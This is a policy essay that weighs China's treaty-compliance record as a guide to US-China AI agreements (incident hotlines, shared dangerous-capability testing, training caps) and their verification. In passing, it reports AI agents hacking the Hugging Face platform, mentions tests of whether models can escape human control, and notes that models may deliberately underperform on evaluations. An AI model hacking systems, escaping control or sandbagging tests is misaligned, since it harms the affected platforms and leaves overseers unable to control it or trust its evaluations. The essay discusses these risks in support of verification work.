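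China's caution in choosing its commitments is mildly reassuring about whether it will keep a pledge it freely makes, but its record of keeping such pledges is much weaker evidence that one would hold it to a course it had come to regret. Comparing China's conduct after a promise with its earlier conduct, and with that of states that made no such promise, would help show whether the promise changed its behavior. The 2015 hacking pledge is weak evidence of such a change, because the observed break-ins began to fall more than a year before it.

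### One reputation or several?

Pompeo's remark that Beijing treats agreements as suggestions assumes that a state is about equally trustworthy in everything. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state has several reputations, which are often quite different. They give the example of a teenager who builds a website badly. An employer who has known him for years will conclude that he is bad at programming, but may still trust him to look after the house.

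Different promises become harder to keep at different times. A recession may tempt a government to raise tariffs without affecting its willingness to observe an arms treaty. Downs and Jones therefore think that breaking one agreement should reduce confidence in another only if the same kinds of pressure affect both and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. A state that breaks an agreement it values highly will probably break a less valued one under the same pressure, but breaking the less valued one doesn't imply that it would break the other.

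On this view, China's keeping its rare-earth duties after losing a nearly identical WTO case is relevant to later disputes over rare-earth licences, but foam makers' use of CFC-11 is almost irrelevant to nuclear testing. Governments seem to draw similar distinctions. Downs and Jones point out that the United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry to the WTO over human rights, but did not also threaten to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements.

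The argument against using a state's breaches in one field to judge its reliability in another is weaker if breaches in different fields have a common cause. For example, a leader who thinks treaties bind only weak states would be unreliable in every field.

Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, doubts that a state's past behaviour affects the credibility of its threats, even within one field. *The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) examines how German leaders judged British and French threats in the 1930s. Press found that they believed the threats when the military balance favoured Britain and France and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany, whatever commitments the two countries had kept or broken before. His doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, covers the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962, when the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats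 and backed down, yet American and British leaders took its threats increasingly seriously.

If Press is right, anyone predicting China's conduct should study its current power and interests and largely ignore its history. But his evidence concerns what leaders believed, not whether they were right. In October 1962 the Soviet Union backed down again, over Cuba, as its record would have suggested.

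In the most direct reply, *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue that it makes little sense to contrast interests with past behaviour, because governments infer one another's interests partly from past actions. By the time a crisis starts, leaders have already absorbed that information and may have no reason to mention it, so a historian who reads only the records of the crisis could miss it. For example, before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not respond with force.

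Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their argument with data on military disputes from 1816 to 2001. A country that had backed down without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not backed down for ten years. When they left out the country that had won the earlier dispute, the risk was still about 60% higher. Backing down over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, but backing down over something else had a much smaller and statistically uncertain effect, which fits the view that states have several reputations.

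These studies are about resolve, or willingness to risk war, and a resolute state can still break its promises. Research summarised in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* is more relevant. It found that other states seek out countries that honour their alliances and give them better terms than they give countries that break their word. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of recent books, describes scholars as moving towards agreement that reputation matters, at least under certain conditions.

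The evidence supports starting with a state's current interests and using its past behaviour in the same field to estimate them. Behaviour in distant fields deserves much less weight unless there is a specific reason to think it has the same causes.

### Breaches that nobody measures

A state's known treaty record includes only the breaches that someone has detected. Downs and colleagues cite a study of the interwar naval treaties which argues that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. One Japanese cruiser, the Atago, was 20% larger than Japan had announced. An American who judged Japan by the breaches known at the time would have overestimated its compliance.

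Suppose a state breaches its environmental commitments 10 times and its military commitments 20 times, and outsiders detect 80% of the environmental breaches but only 10% of the military ones. They will know of eight environmental breaches and two military ones. They may well conclude that the state takes its military commitments more seriously, even though it breached them twice as often.

This bias can distort China's record in both directions. Its environmental record can look worse than India's or Russia's because stations abroad measure China's industrial gases but not theirs. Its military record could look better than it is because no foreign inspector visits the army's toxin laboratories.

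Anyone who counts a state's treaty breaches should also estimate how likely outsiders would have been to notice one. Better instruments can make a record look worse when nothing else has changed, as they did with air pollution in Chinese cities.

### When the accuser is a rival

Much of the public evidence against China on security comes from the US State Department, and the best-known yearly review of China's trade promises comes from the US trade representative. China has copied the practice. When its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, released its annual report on American trade compliance in October 2025, it called its assessment "objective" and described recent American tariffs and other trade measures as severe violations. In these reports, each government examines only the other's conduct, decides which evidence to publish, and can time the release to suit its diplomacy.

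The accusations may still be true, since a rival has more reason than anyone else to look for breaches and often has the best means of finding them. Rivals also sometimes stay quiet. American officials knew about or suspected some of Japan's naval violations, but domestic politics discouraged them from responding strongly.

Downs and Jones think most suspected breaches are real, partly because both sides have an incentive to reduce harmful mistakes. This reasoning is persuasive for a treaty with inspectors or a court, but less so when the accuser keeps its evidence secret and the accused government gains nothing by opening its files.

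An accusation deserves more weight if someone with different interests confirms it, as the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel did over CFC-11. A government's statements are also more credible when they go against its usual position, as when the State Department eventually accepted China's chemical weapons declaration.

If an allied government, a think tank and a newspaper all rely on the same American report, their agreement adds very little evidence because they are all one source.

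### Compared with whom?

A compliance rate of 86% could be good or bad, depending on the rates of other states. Critics of China often leave out this comparison, and other large powers also break their commitments.

Several governments violated the trade agreement that preceded the WTO. The European Community subsidized oilseed processors, the United States limited sugar imports, Japan restricted beef and citrus imports, and Canada limited exports of unprocessed salmon and herring. Some governments have also been slower than China to obey WTO rulings. After losing a case in 1998, the European Union kept its ban on hormone-treated beef and put up with retaliatory American tariffs. The United States lost a case about online gambling to Antigua and Barbuda in 2005, and for years it neither changed its law nor reached a settlement.

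Both China and the United States have also rejected rulings on matters they regard as vital. China rejected a 2016 arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, and the United States rejected a 1986 International Court of Justice judgment about its support for rebels in Nicaragua.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on US Damage to Global Environmental Governance* (2020) makes much the same case against the United States that American officials make against China. It says the United States decided to leave the Paris Agreement, failed to submit three required climate reports and paid only $1 billion of the $3 billion it had promised to a climate fund for developing countries. By the ministry's figures, the United States also owed $111 million of the $116 million in overdue contributions to another environmental fund. The ministry adds that the United States signed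 but never ratified treaties on biodiversity, hazardous waste and long-lasting pollutants.

These complaints should be sorted in the same way as those against China. Failing to submit a required report is a breach. Leaving a treaty as its terms allow is lawful, and a state doesn't have to carry out a treaty it hasn't ratified. The unpaid $2 billion was a political pledge. The ministry also criticised the United States for cutting its emissions by only 10.2% by 2018, against a target of 17% by 2020. This criticism was premature, because emissions fell sharply in the pandemic and the country met the target.

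A lawful withdrawal can leave other countries as badly off as a breach would. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles in 2019. China has seldom left a major agreement, and the usual complaints are that it reads its promises narrowly and complies late. A country making a deal with China has to worry more about gaps in the text than about the kind of withdrawal that can follow a US election.

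How much a breach reveals about a state depends partly on how other states behaved, though their behavior doesn't excuse it. Simmons found that countries were much more likely to break the IMF rule when others in their region were breaking it. She argues that a breach reveals little about a government's future intentions if many others are doing the same, or if conditions are unusually bad. China's failure to buy enough American goods during the pandemic partly fits this description, but its rare-earth duties don't.

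### How much should one case change a judgement?

The rule for weighing China's denial of a biological weapons programme also applies when a state fails to keep a commitment. An example with invented numbers shows how little a single case may reveal about a state's reliability.

Call the central government sincere if it wants the promise kept, and suppose that someone begins by thinking it equally likely to be sincere or not. The chance of a lapse is 0.5 if the centre is sincere, because local enforcement often fails, and 0.7 if it isn't. After outsiders expose the lapse, a sincere centre cracks down with a probability of 0.9. An insincere one does so with a probability of 0.7, because it also wants to limit the embarrassment. After a lapse followed by a crackdown:

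chance that the centre is sincere = (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.45 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 48%

The lapse lowered the estimate from 50%, and the crackdown brought it most of the way back, so it has hardly moved. Someone who sees proof of good or bad faith in such a case is probably relying on what they already believed.

| What happened | Assumption | Chance that the centre is sincere |
|---|---|---|
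| Lapse, response not yet known | Original numbers | 42% |
| Lapse, then crackdown | Original numbers | 48% |
| Lapse, then crackdown | An insincere centre cracks down with a probability of 0.4, not 0.7 | 62% |
| Lapse, no crackdown | Original numbers | 19% |

If one number is changed so that insincere governments rarely crack down, a crackdown becomes fairly good evidence of sincerity. So people who disagree about what the CFC-11 case shows may actually disagree about how a government that had tolerated the production would have acted once caught. Under the original numbers, the absence of a crackdown is far more informative than a crackdown, which is one reason to give weight to China's slow response on HFC-23.

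Repeating the calculation for every case and combining the results is valid only if the cases are independent. This means that learning of one lapse would not change how likely another seemed to someone who already knew whether the centre was sincere. If the cases were independent, six lapses, each followed by a crackdown, would lower the estimate from 50% to 37%.

Several of the Chinese cases are linked; for instance, one environment ministry oversees CFC-11, CFC-12 and HFC-23. If that ministry has too few inspectors, lapses will tend to occur together even if the leadership is sincere. Once the shortage is known, a second lapse is almost as likely under a sincere leadership as under an insincere one, so it should barely change the estimate of the leadership's sincerity.

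Cases that share a cause, including kept promises, should count as little more than one case. China's rapid expansion of wind and solar power helped it pass its target for those sources, raise the non-fossil share of its energy and hold down its emissions, so these successes are not three separate signs of good faith.

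## What the record can and cannot show about an AI agreement

None of China's earlier promises concerned advanced AI, so using them to predict how it would treat an AI pledge is arguing by analogy, and the prediction can depend on which promise is compared. China cracked down on CFC-11 within months of its exposure, which suggests that Beijing would correct an AI breach, but the hacking charges suggest that it might approve one.

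### Matching a pledge to past cases

A fairer way to choose has four steps:

1. State the pledge as conduct that someone could check, with a number or date if possible.
2. Describe it by five features: how much the state would gain by cheating, how many actors it has to police, how visible a breach is from outside, how long detection takes, and whether the central government itself wants the limit.
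3. Find the past cases with the most similar features, whatever their subject.
4. Look for important differences and adjust the prediction for each.

The gain from cheating and what the central government wants indicate how likely a deliberate breach is. The number of actors indicates how easily Beijing could fail to prevent a breach. Visibility and delay affect how much harm a breach does before other countries can respond.

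| Past case | Gain from cheating | Actors to police | Visible from outside? | Delay before detection | Did Beijing want the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | Very small | Many small workshops | Yes, through air samples | About 5 years | Yes |
| HFC-23 | Small | About two dozen plants | Yes, in the east | About 5 years, and 8 to locate the source | Partly |
| Rare-earth duties | Large | One government | Fully | None | No |
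| North Korean coal | Moderate | Importers, ports and ships | Mostly | Weeks to months | Sometimes |
| Large nuclear tests | Large | One government | Almost fully | Hours | Apparently |
| Commercial hacking | Large | Several agencies and their contractors | Poorly | About 3 years | Doubtful |
| Military toxin research | Possibly large | A few institutes | Hardly at all | Unknown | Unknown |

These entries are judgements, and seven cases can't prove a rule. But they do count against the idea that visibility alone secures compliance, since China openly maintained its rare-earth duties for years. The right intentions in Beijing aren't enough either. Workshops made illegal CFC-11 for years, though the central government had no apparent wish for it. China has best kept the ban on large nuclear tests, where the central government accepts the limit and other countries would notice a breach at once.

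### Three possible AI pledges

The same features can describe three pledges of increasing depth. The first is a hotline for AI incidents, which the two governments have agreed to in principle. The second is shared testing, in which each government has its leading developers test their models for dangerous capabilities by agreed methods and gives the other government the results. The third is a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model.

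| Feature | Incident hotline | Shared testing | Training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | Small, except in a crisis | Moderate | Very large |
| Actors to police | A few agencies and the main developers | Perhaps one or two dozen developers | Developers, cloud companies and other owners of many AI chips |
| Visible from outside? | Only if the incident becomes public | Yes for models that anyone can download, poorly for others | Large sites yes, what they compute no |
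| Likely delay before detection | Hours to never | Months | Unknown without inspections |
| Does Beijing want it? | Probably | Partly | No sign of it yet |
| Nearest past case | Biological weapons declarations | HFC-23 reports | Moratorium on nuclear tests |

### An incident hotline

The United States has proposed alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok mention an incident that might qualify, the July 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents, which are AI programs that act on their own. A 2024 article in Lawfare argued for a hotline using the example of an American autonomous weapon malfunctioning in the South China Sea. Washington might then want to tell Beijing quickly that the weapon's behaviour was unintended.

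The nearest precedent for an AI hotline is China's yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. China files them on time, but outsiders can't tell what it leaves out. It would probably run a hotline similarly, answering routine messages but not reporting some embarrassing incidents.

Alerts differ from declarations in how quickly they must arrive, because a declaration can still be useful months late, while an alert may be worthless after a few hours. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of proposals from 2026, finds that the existing lines between the two governments fall short on speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. China's record in crises is also worse than its record of filing forms. Calls failed after the Belgrade bombing, and China suspended arms control talks in 2024.

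Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss encounters at sea and in the air. They conclude that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. The agreement has lasted, but China cancelled its meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed in 2024. A hotline that works the same way would be useful for routine problems but might go unanswered during the worst ones.

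That would still do little harm, because a hotline commits governments to very little. The main danger is that one government would take the other's silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

### Shared testing for dangerous capabilities

Bessent expects the new dialogue to cover testing methods. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately escape human control.

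A pledge to run such tests and report the results would resemble China's duty to report HFC-23 emissions. In both cases the companies are few and known, compliance (running the tests or destroying the gas) costs them fairly little, and the government gets its figures from them. For HFC-23, those figures were several times too low, and Beijing was slow to investigate after outsiders published better ones.

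Foreign laboratories can check the reported test results of many leading Chinese AI models by repeating the tests, because the developers let anyone download the models. This is a better check than the Gosan station in South Korea provides on HFC-23 by sampling the air, because it covers a particular model from a named company. Foreign laboratories can't repeat tests on models that a company uses only internally. Repeated tests could also be wrong if a model performs below its ability, a problem that researchers have not solved.

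Some Chinese experts also want stronger checks. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* for repeatable third-party tests and tamper-evident records of what a model did. Dong adds that modern cryptography can prove such things to an outsider without revealing the model or its data.

Joint testing also carries risks that did not arise with factory gases. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that tests for biological or nuclear dangers can reveal national secrets, and that safety research sometimes makes models more capable. They consider joint work on verification methods and common protocols safer. Sheehan would accept some leakage, and says the United States should want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and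 only 2% more capable. There is a Cold War precedent for such sharing. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonations.

### A cap on large training runs

A training cap most resembles the moratorium on nuclear tests. Both restrict an activity of great strategic value, and Beijing could comply with either by controlling a fairly small number of organisations. Large breaches of either are also easier to detect than small ones.

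However, the likeness fails in several ways:

- China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and had a working arsenal before it stopped. A cap on training might stop it while it was still behind the United States.
- A nuclear explosion sends a signal through the ground that other countries can record. A training run sends none, and from outside a data centre that is training a model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions.
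- An explosion of 500 tonnes is as powerful today as it was in 1996. Better training methods let developers get more capable models from the same amount of computing, so a cap that never changed would gradually allow more dangerous models.
- Private companies do most of the training, while only governments test nuclear weapons.

The most important difference is that Beijing accepted the moratorium but has not asked for a cap. Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown and tighter controls on chip exports to China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, report that China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering" and Global Times a "Cold War script". But they found more scepticism than outright rejection among Chinese technology and policy experts. Some influential experts told them privately that they were increasingly worried about the risks and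 interested in a slowdown as one response.

Chinese officials may be moving in that direction too. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a November article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. The article didn't call for slowing down. Trump has not asked for a cap either. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), he wrote in September that the only guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president.

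### What a five-year delay would mean

In the five years before outsiders exposed the illegal CFC-11, each year of cheating did roughly as much harm as the last.

In AI, the harm from each extra year would probably grow. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) how fast the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024. If that growth continued, then after a delay of any length:

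growth in quarterly sales = 2^(months of delay ÷ 9)

| Delay before detection | Growth in the computing power sold each quarter |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times |
| 9 months | 2 times |
| 2 years | 6 times |
| 3 years | 16 times |
| 5 years | about 100 times |

The last nine months would account for about half of the computing power sold over the five years, so the final part of a long delay matters most.

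These figures describe the world market and don't measure how far one country would get by cheating. American export controls limit China's share of the chips, and a model trained with a hundred times more computing power isn't a hundred times more capable. Growth may also slow. If sales doubled every 18 months, they would grow only about tenfold in five years. An agreement that capped training would probably restrict chip sales too.

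Even so, a breach would have to be detected within months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The United States could lose its lead if a Chinese breach stayed hidden for longer than that. Hardly any of the past breaches that China hid or failed to notice came to light that fast.

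Quick detection also reduces how much the parties need to trust each other. Suppose a government compares signing an agreement with not signing one. It gains if the other side complies and loses if the other side cheats. Signing is worthwhile if its confidence in the other side is at least:

required confidence = loss if cheated ÷ (loss if cheated + gain if both comply)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would gain 10 from an agreement if China complied and lose 30 if China cheated. The government would need to be at least 75% confident that China would comply. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to cut the loss to 10, it would need to be only 50% confident. For a hotline the loss is close to zero, so even a very distrustful government could reasonably agree to one. China's record therefore matters a great deal for a cap on training and very little for a hotline.

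### What the verification proposals require

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
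| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules for computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

The last row counts against the American account of the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions. The third row covers a training cap. Satellites and spies can find large data centres, but Harack and colleagues think these methods can't reliably show what the chips inside are doing. Their report therefore proposes monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. The two sides could use that separate centre to confirm whether a computation followed the rules without exposing company or military secrets.

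The Oxford researchers deliberately chose assumptions that made their task harder, such as that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work. Their conclusion about data centres is therefore fairly encouraging, but it depends on years of investment that governments have barely begun.

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted an agreement that measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computers perform. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of that size. This would be an extremely deep commitment, because the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model, released in January 2025.

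To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check how their owners use them. A council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement, and each country could also investigate independently. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, that secrets could leak and that the plan lacks political support. They suggest reaching the agreement in stages.

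In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a more cautious joint proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. One such claim, given in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by two companies that build verification tools, is that certain chips are only running finished models, not training new ones. Shih and colleagues group the methods into three kinds, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that some are much more developed than others. The joint authorship is a modest sign that verification is not only an American demand, although the researchers don't speak for their governments.

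All three proposals draw on earlier agreements. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which became possible partly because negotiators had found new ways to check missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that inspectors could use physical measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but that no equally accepted measurement shows whether an AI system is dangerous. A cap on computing avoids part of this problem because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

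*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to nuclear inspectors, who combine records of material with site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. It quotes another researcher as saying that good preparation could reduce the difficulties to "levels that were successfully managed in nuclear arms control". Scher and colleagues would also use challenge inspections like those in the chemical weapons treaty, but the right to request them under that treaty went unused for 25 years, so it may provide little assurance.

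Finding chips is only part of verifying an AI agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of verification methods, cites an analysis showing that outsiders can detect a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. Such a site could, by rough calculation, perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so a cap that low can't be verified just by spotting buildings from outside. The review also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what should happen after someone detects a violation. China's past conduct is most relevant to these two questions. In the HFC-23 case, for instance, good measurements led to years of argument over whom to blame.

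### Evidence from China's own AI rules and companies

China's domestic AI rules offer more direct evidence than its record on ozone chemicals does. Sheehan calls them the most extensive and detailed in the world. Companies have to register and test models before offering them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reported that 346 generative AI services had registered by the end of March 2025.

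Enforcement is uneven because the regulator relies heavily on campaigns. It said that the first phase of a 2025 campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules, which shows that it can act on a large scale but also that it had failed to stop many products earlier. The rules have focused mainly on AI output that reaches the public, and the 2023 measures on generative AI exempt models that a company develops but doesn't release. China's regulators therefore have plenty of practice at controlling chatbot output, but a training cap would require them to supervise development work that these rules don't cover.

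The strictness of the rules also varies over time. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that policy has swung between control and growth, depending on how leaders saw China's technological position and its economy. Beijing might face pressure to loosen a limit it accepted while confident if it later believed that China was falling behind.

Chinese developers have also made voluntary promises. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments arranged by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised measures such as safety teams and testing but gave few numbers or dates, so it is hard to tell whether they did what they promised.

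An international pledge made in Seoul in 2024 allows a clearer test. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 explaining which risks it would consider intolerable. Three of the 20 companies that eventually signed were Chinese: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. In 2025 the American evaluation group METR listed 12 companies with such policies, all of them signatories. The eight signatories missing from the list were the three Chinese companies and five others, including Mistral and IBM. Three companies are too few to support a conclusion about Chinese developers in general. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that had not signed, published its own framework in July 2025.

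The US accusations of distillation are the most recent evidence about these companies. Lim and Kok report that the six firms include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, so the practice may have broken a contract. But no treaty or public pledge bans it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks that July. Beijing is accused of probably knowing about the distillation, but not of ordering it.

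If the accusations are true, they still show that Chinese companies strongly want to catch up and that Beijing doesn't stop them when no rule requires it to. This helps in estimating how tempting it would be to break a future AI pledge.

### The sceptical case

Sceptics can argue that a training cap combines the worst features of the past cases, because the gain from cheating would be larger than in any of them and outsiders would see little. The 2015 hacking pledge had similar features, and if the American charges are true, a national intelligence agency kept stealing after it was made. An analysis published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Beijing uses every tool of state power to give Chinese companies an advantage in technology.

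A breach might also be impossible to undo. Exposure and a crackdown worked fairly well for CFC-11, and emissions fell once the illegal workshops closed. The same response would come too late for a trained model, because it is a file that its owner can copy and keep.

One reply is that these arguments count against an unverified cap but have little bearing on a hotline or shared testing. Another is that without an agreement, China could train the same models legally and nobody would have a right to inspect its data centres. An agreement would therefore leave the United States worse off only if the country slowed its own developers more than it otherwise would, or watched China less closely. Both could happen, and Japan's undetected naval violations between the world wars are a warning about watching less closely.

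Sceptics are right that China's record can't justify a cap on AI training that relies on trust. But the record doesn't rule out a cap with strong inspections, because no past case combined such inspections with a limit that China disliked.

### The hopeful case

The Communist Party's own interests support a more hopeful view. The party insists on controlling information, companies and the army, so it has good reason to fear machines that nobody controls. If Chinese leaders came to believe that advanced AI posed such a danger, a cap would protect them too, as the nuclear test moratorium does. They could also enforce it, since the main developers are few and well known and already answer to a regulator. Beijing can act quickly, as it did when it halted imports of North Korean coal in 2017.

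ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) says the two countries don't need similar laws or values to report incidents and test models together, and compares this to American and Soviet work on nuclear safety. Sheehan thinks trust is unrealistic and unnecessary. In his view, officials who talk regularly can learn whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if they can't tell whether it will act.

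But China's ability to enforce a limit doesn't mean it would want to. Its government could use the same power that lets it close a laboratory overnight to protect a secret one. Chinese leaders would have to fear losing control of AI more than losing the race, and the *Qiushi* article is only early evidence that some of them might. Sheehan himself doubts that binding agreements are possible now, and warns that safety measures adopted as a half-hearted concession won't work.

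The case for optimism is fairly strong for hotlines and testing, where both governments' interests already align. Optimism about a cap depends on a prediction that Chinese priorities will change.

### China's doubts about Washington

Chinese officials can make most of the same sceptical arguments about the United States. It has more of the leading developers, so a secret American training run might be more valuable than a Chinese one. It left the Iran nuclear deal and has twice left the Paris Agreement, so Beijing has to consider whether the next president might leave any AI agreement too.

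Chinese commentators also doubt American motives. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate aim to contain China and preserve US dominance. The article reflects the official line, but the experts' suspicion has some basis. Amodei's essay did propose using export controls to preserve the American lead while developers slowed down. A new American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who see the new chip curbs as a test of the improved relationship.

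Washington has also been vague about its promises. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that after the May summit, Beijing formally announced the AI dialogue, while Washington did not at first issue a matching statement. In Shenzhen, the roles were reversed on military AI.

Some of these doubts are self-serving, as some American ones are. But China would have as much reason as the United States to demand inspections before accepting a cap. Chinese inspectors would need to learn what the chips in American data centres were doing, including chips that run secret work for the US government. Congress might be as reluctant to accept Chinese inspectors as the Chinese army would be to accept American ones.
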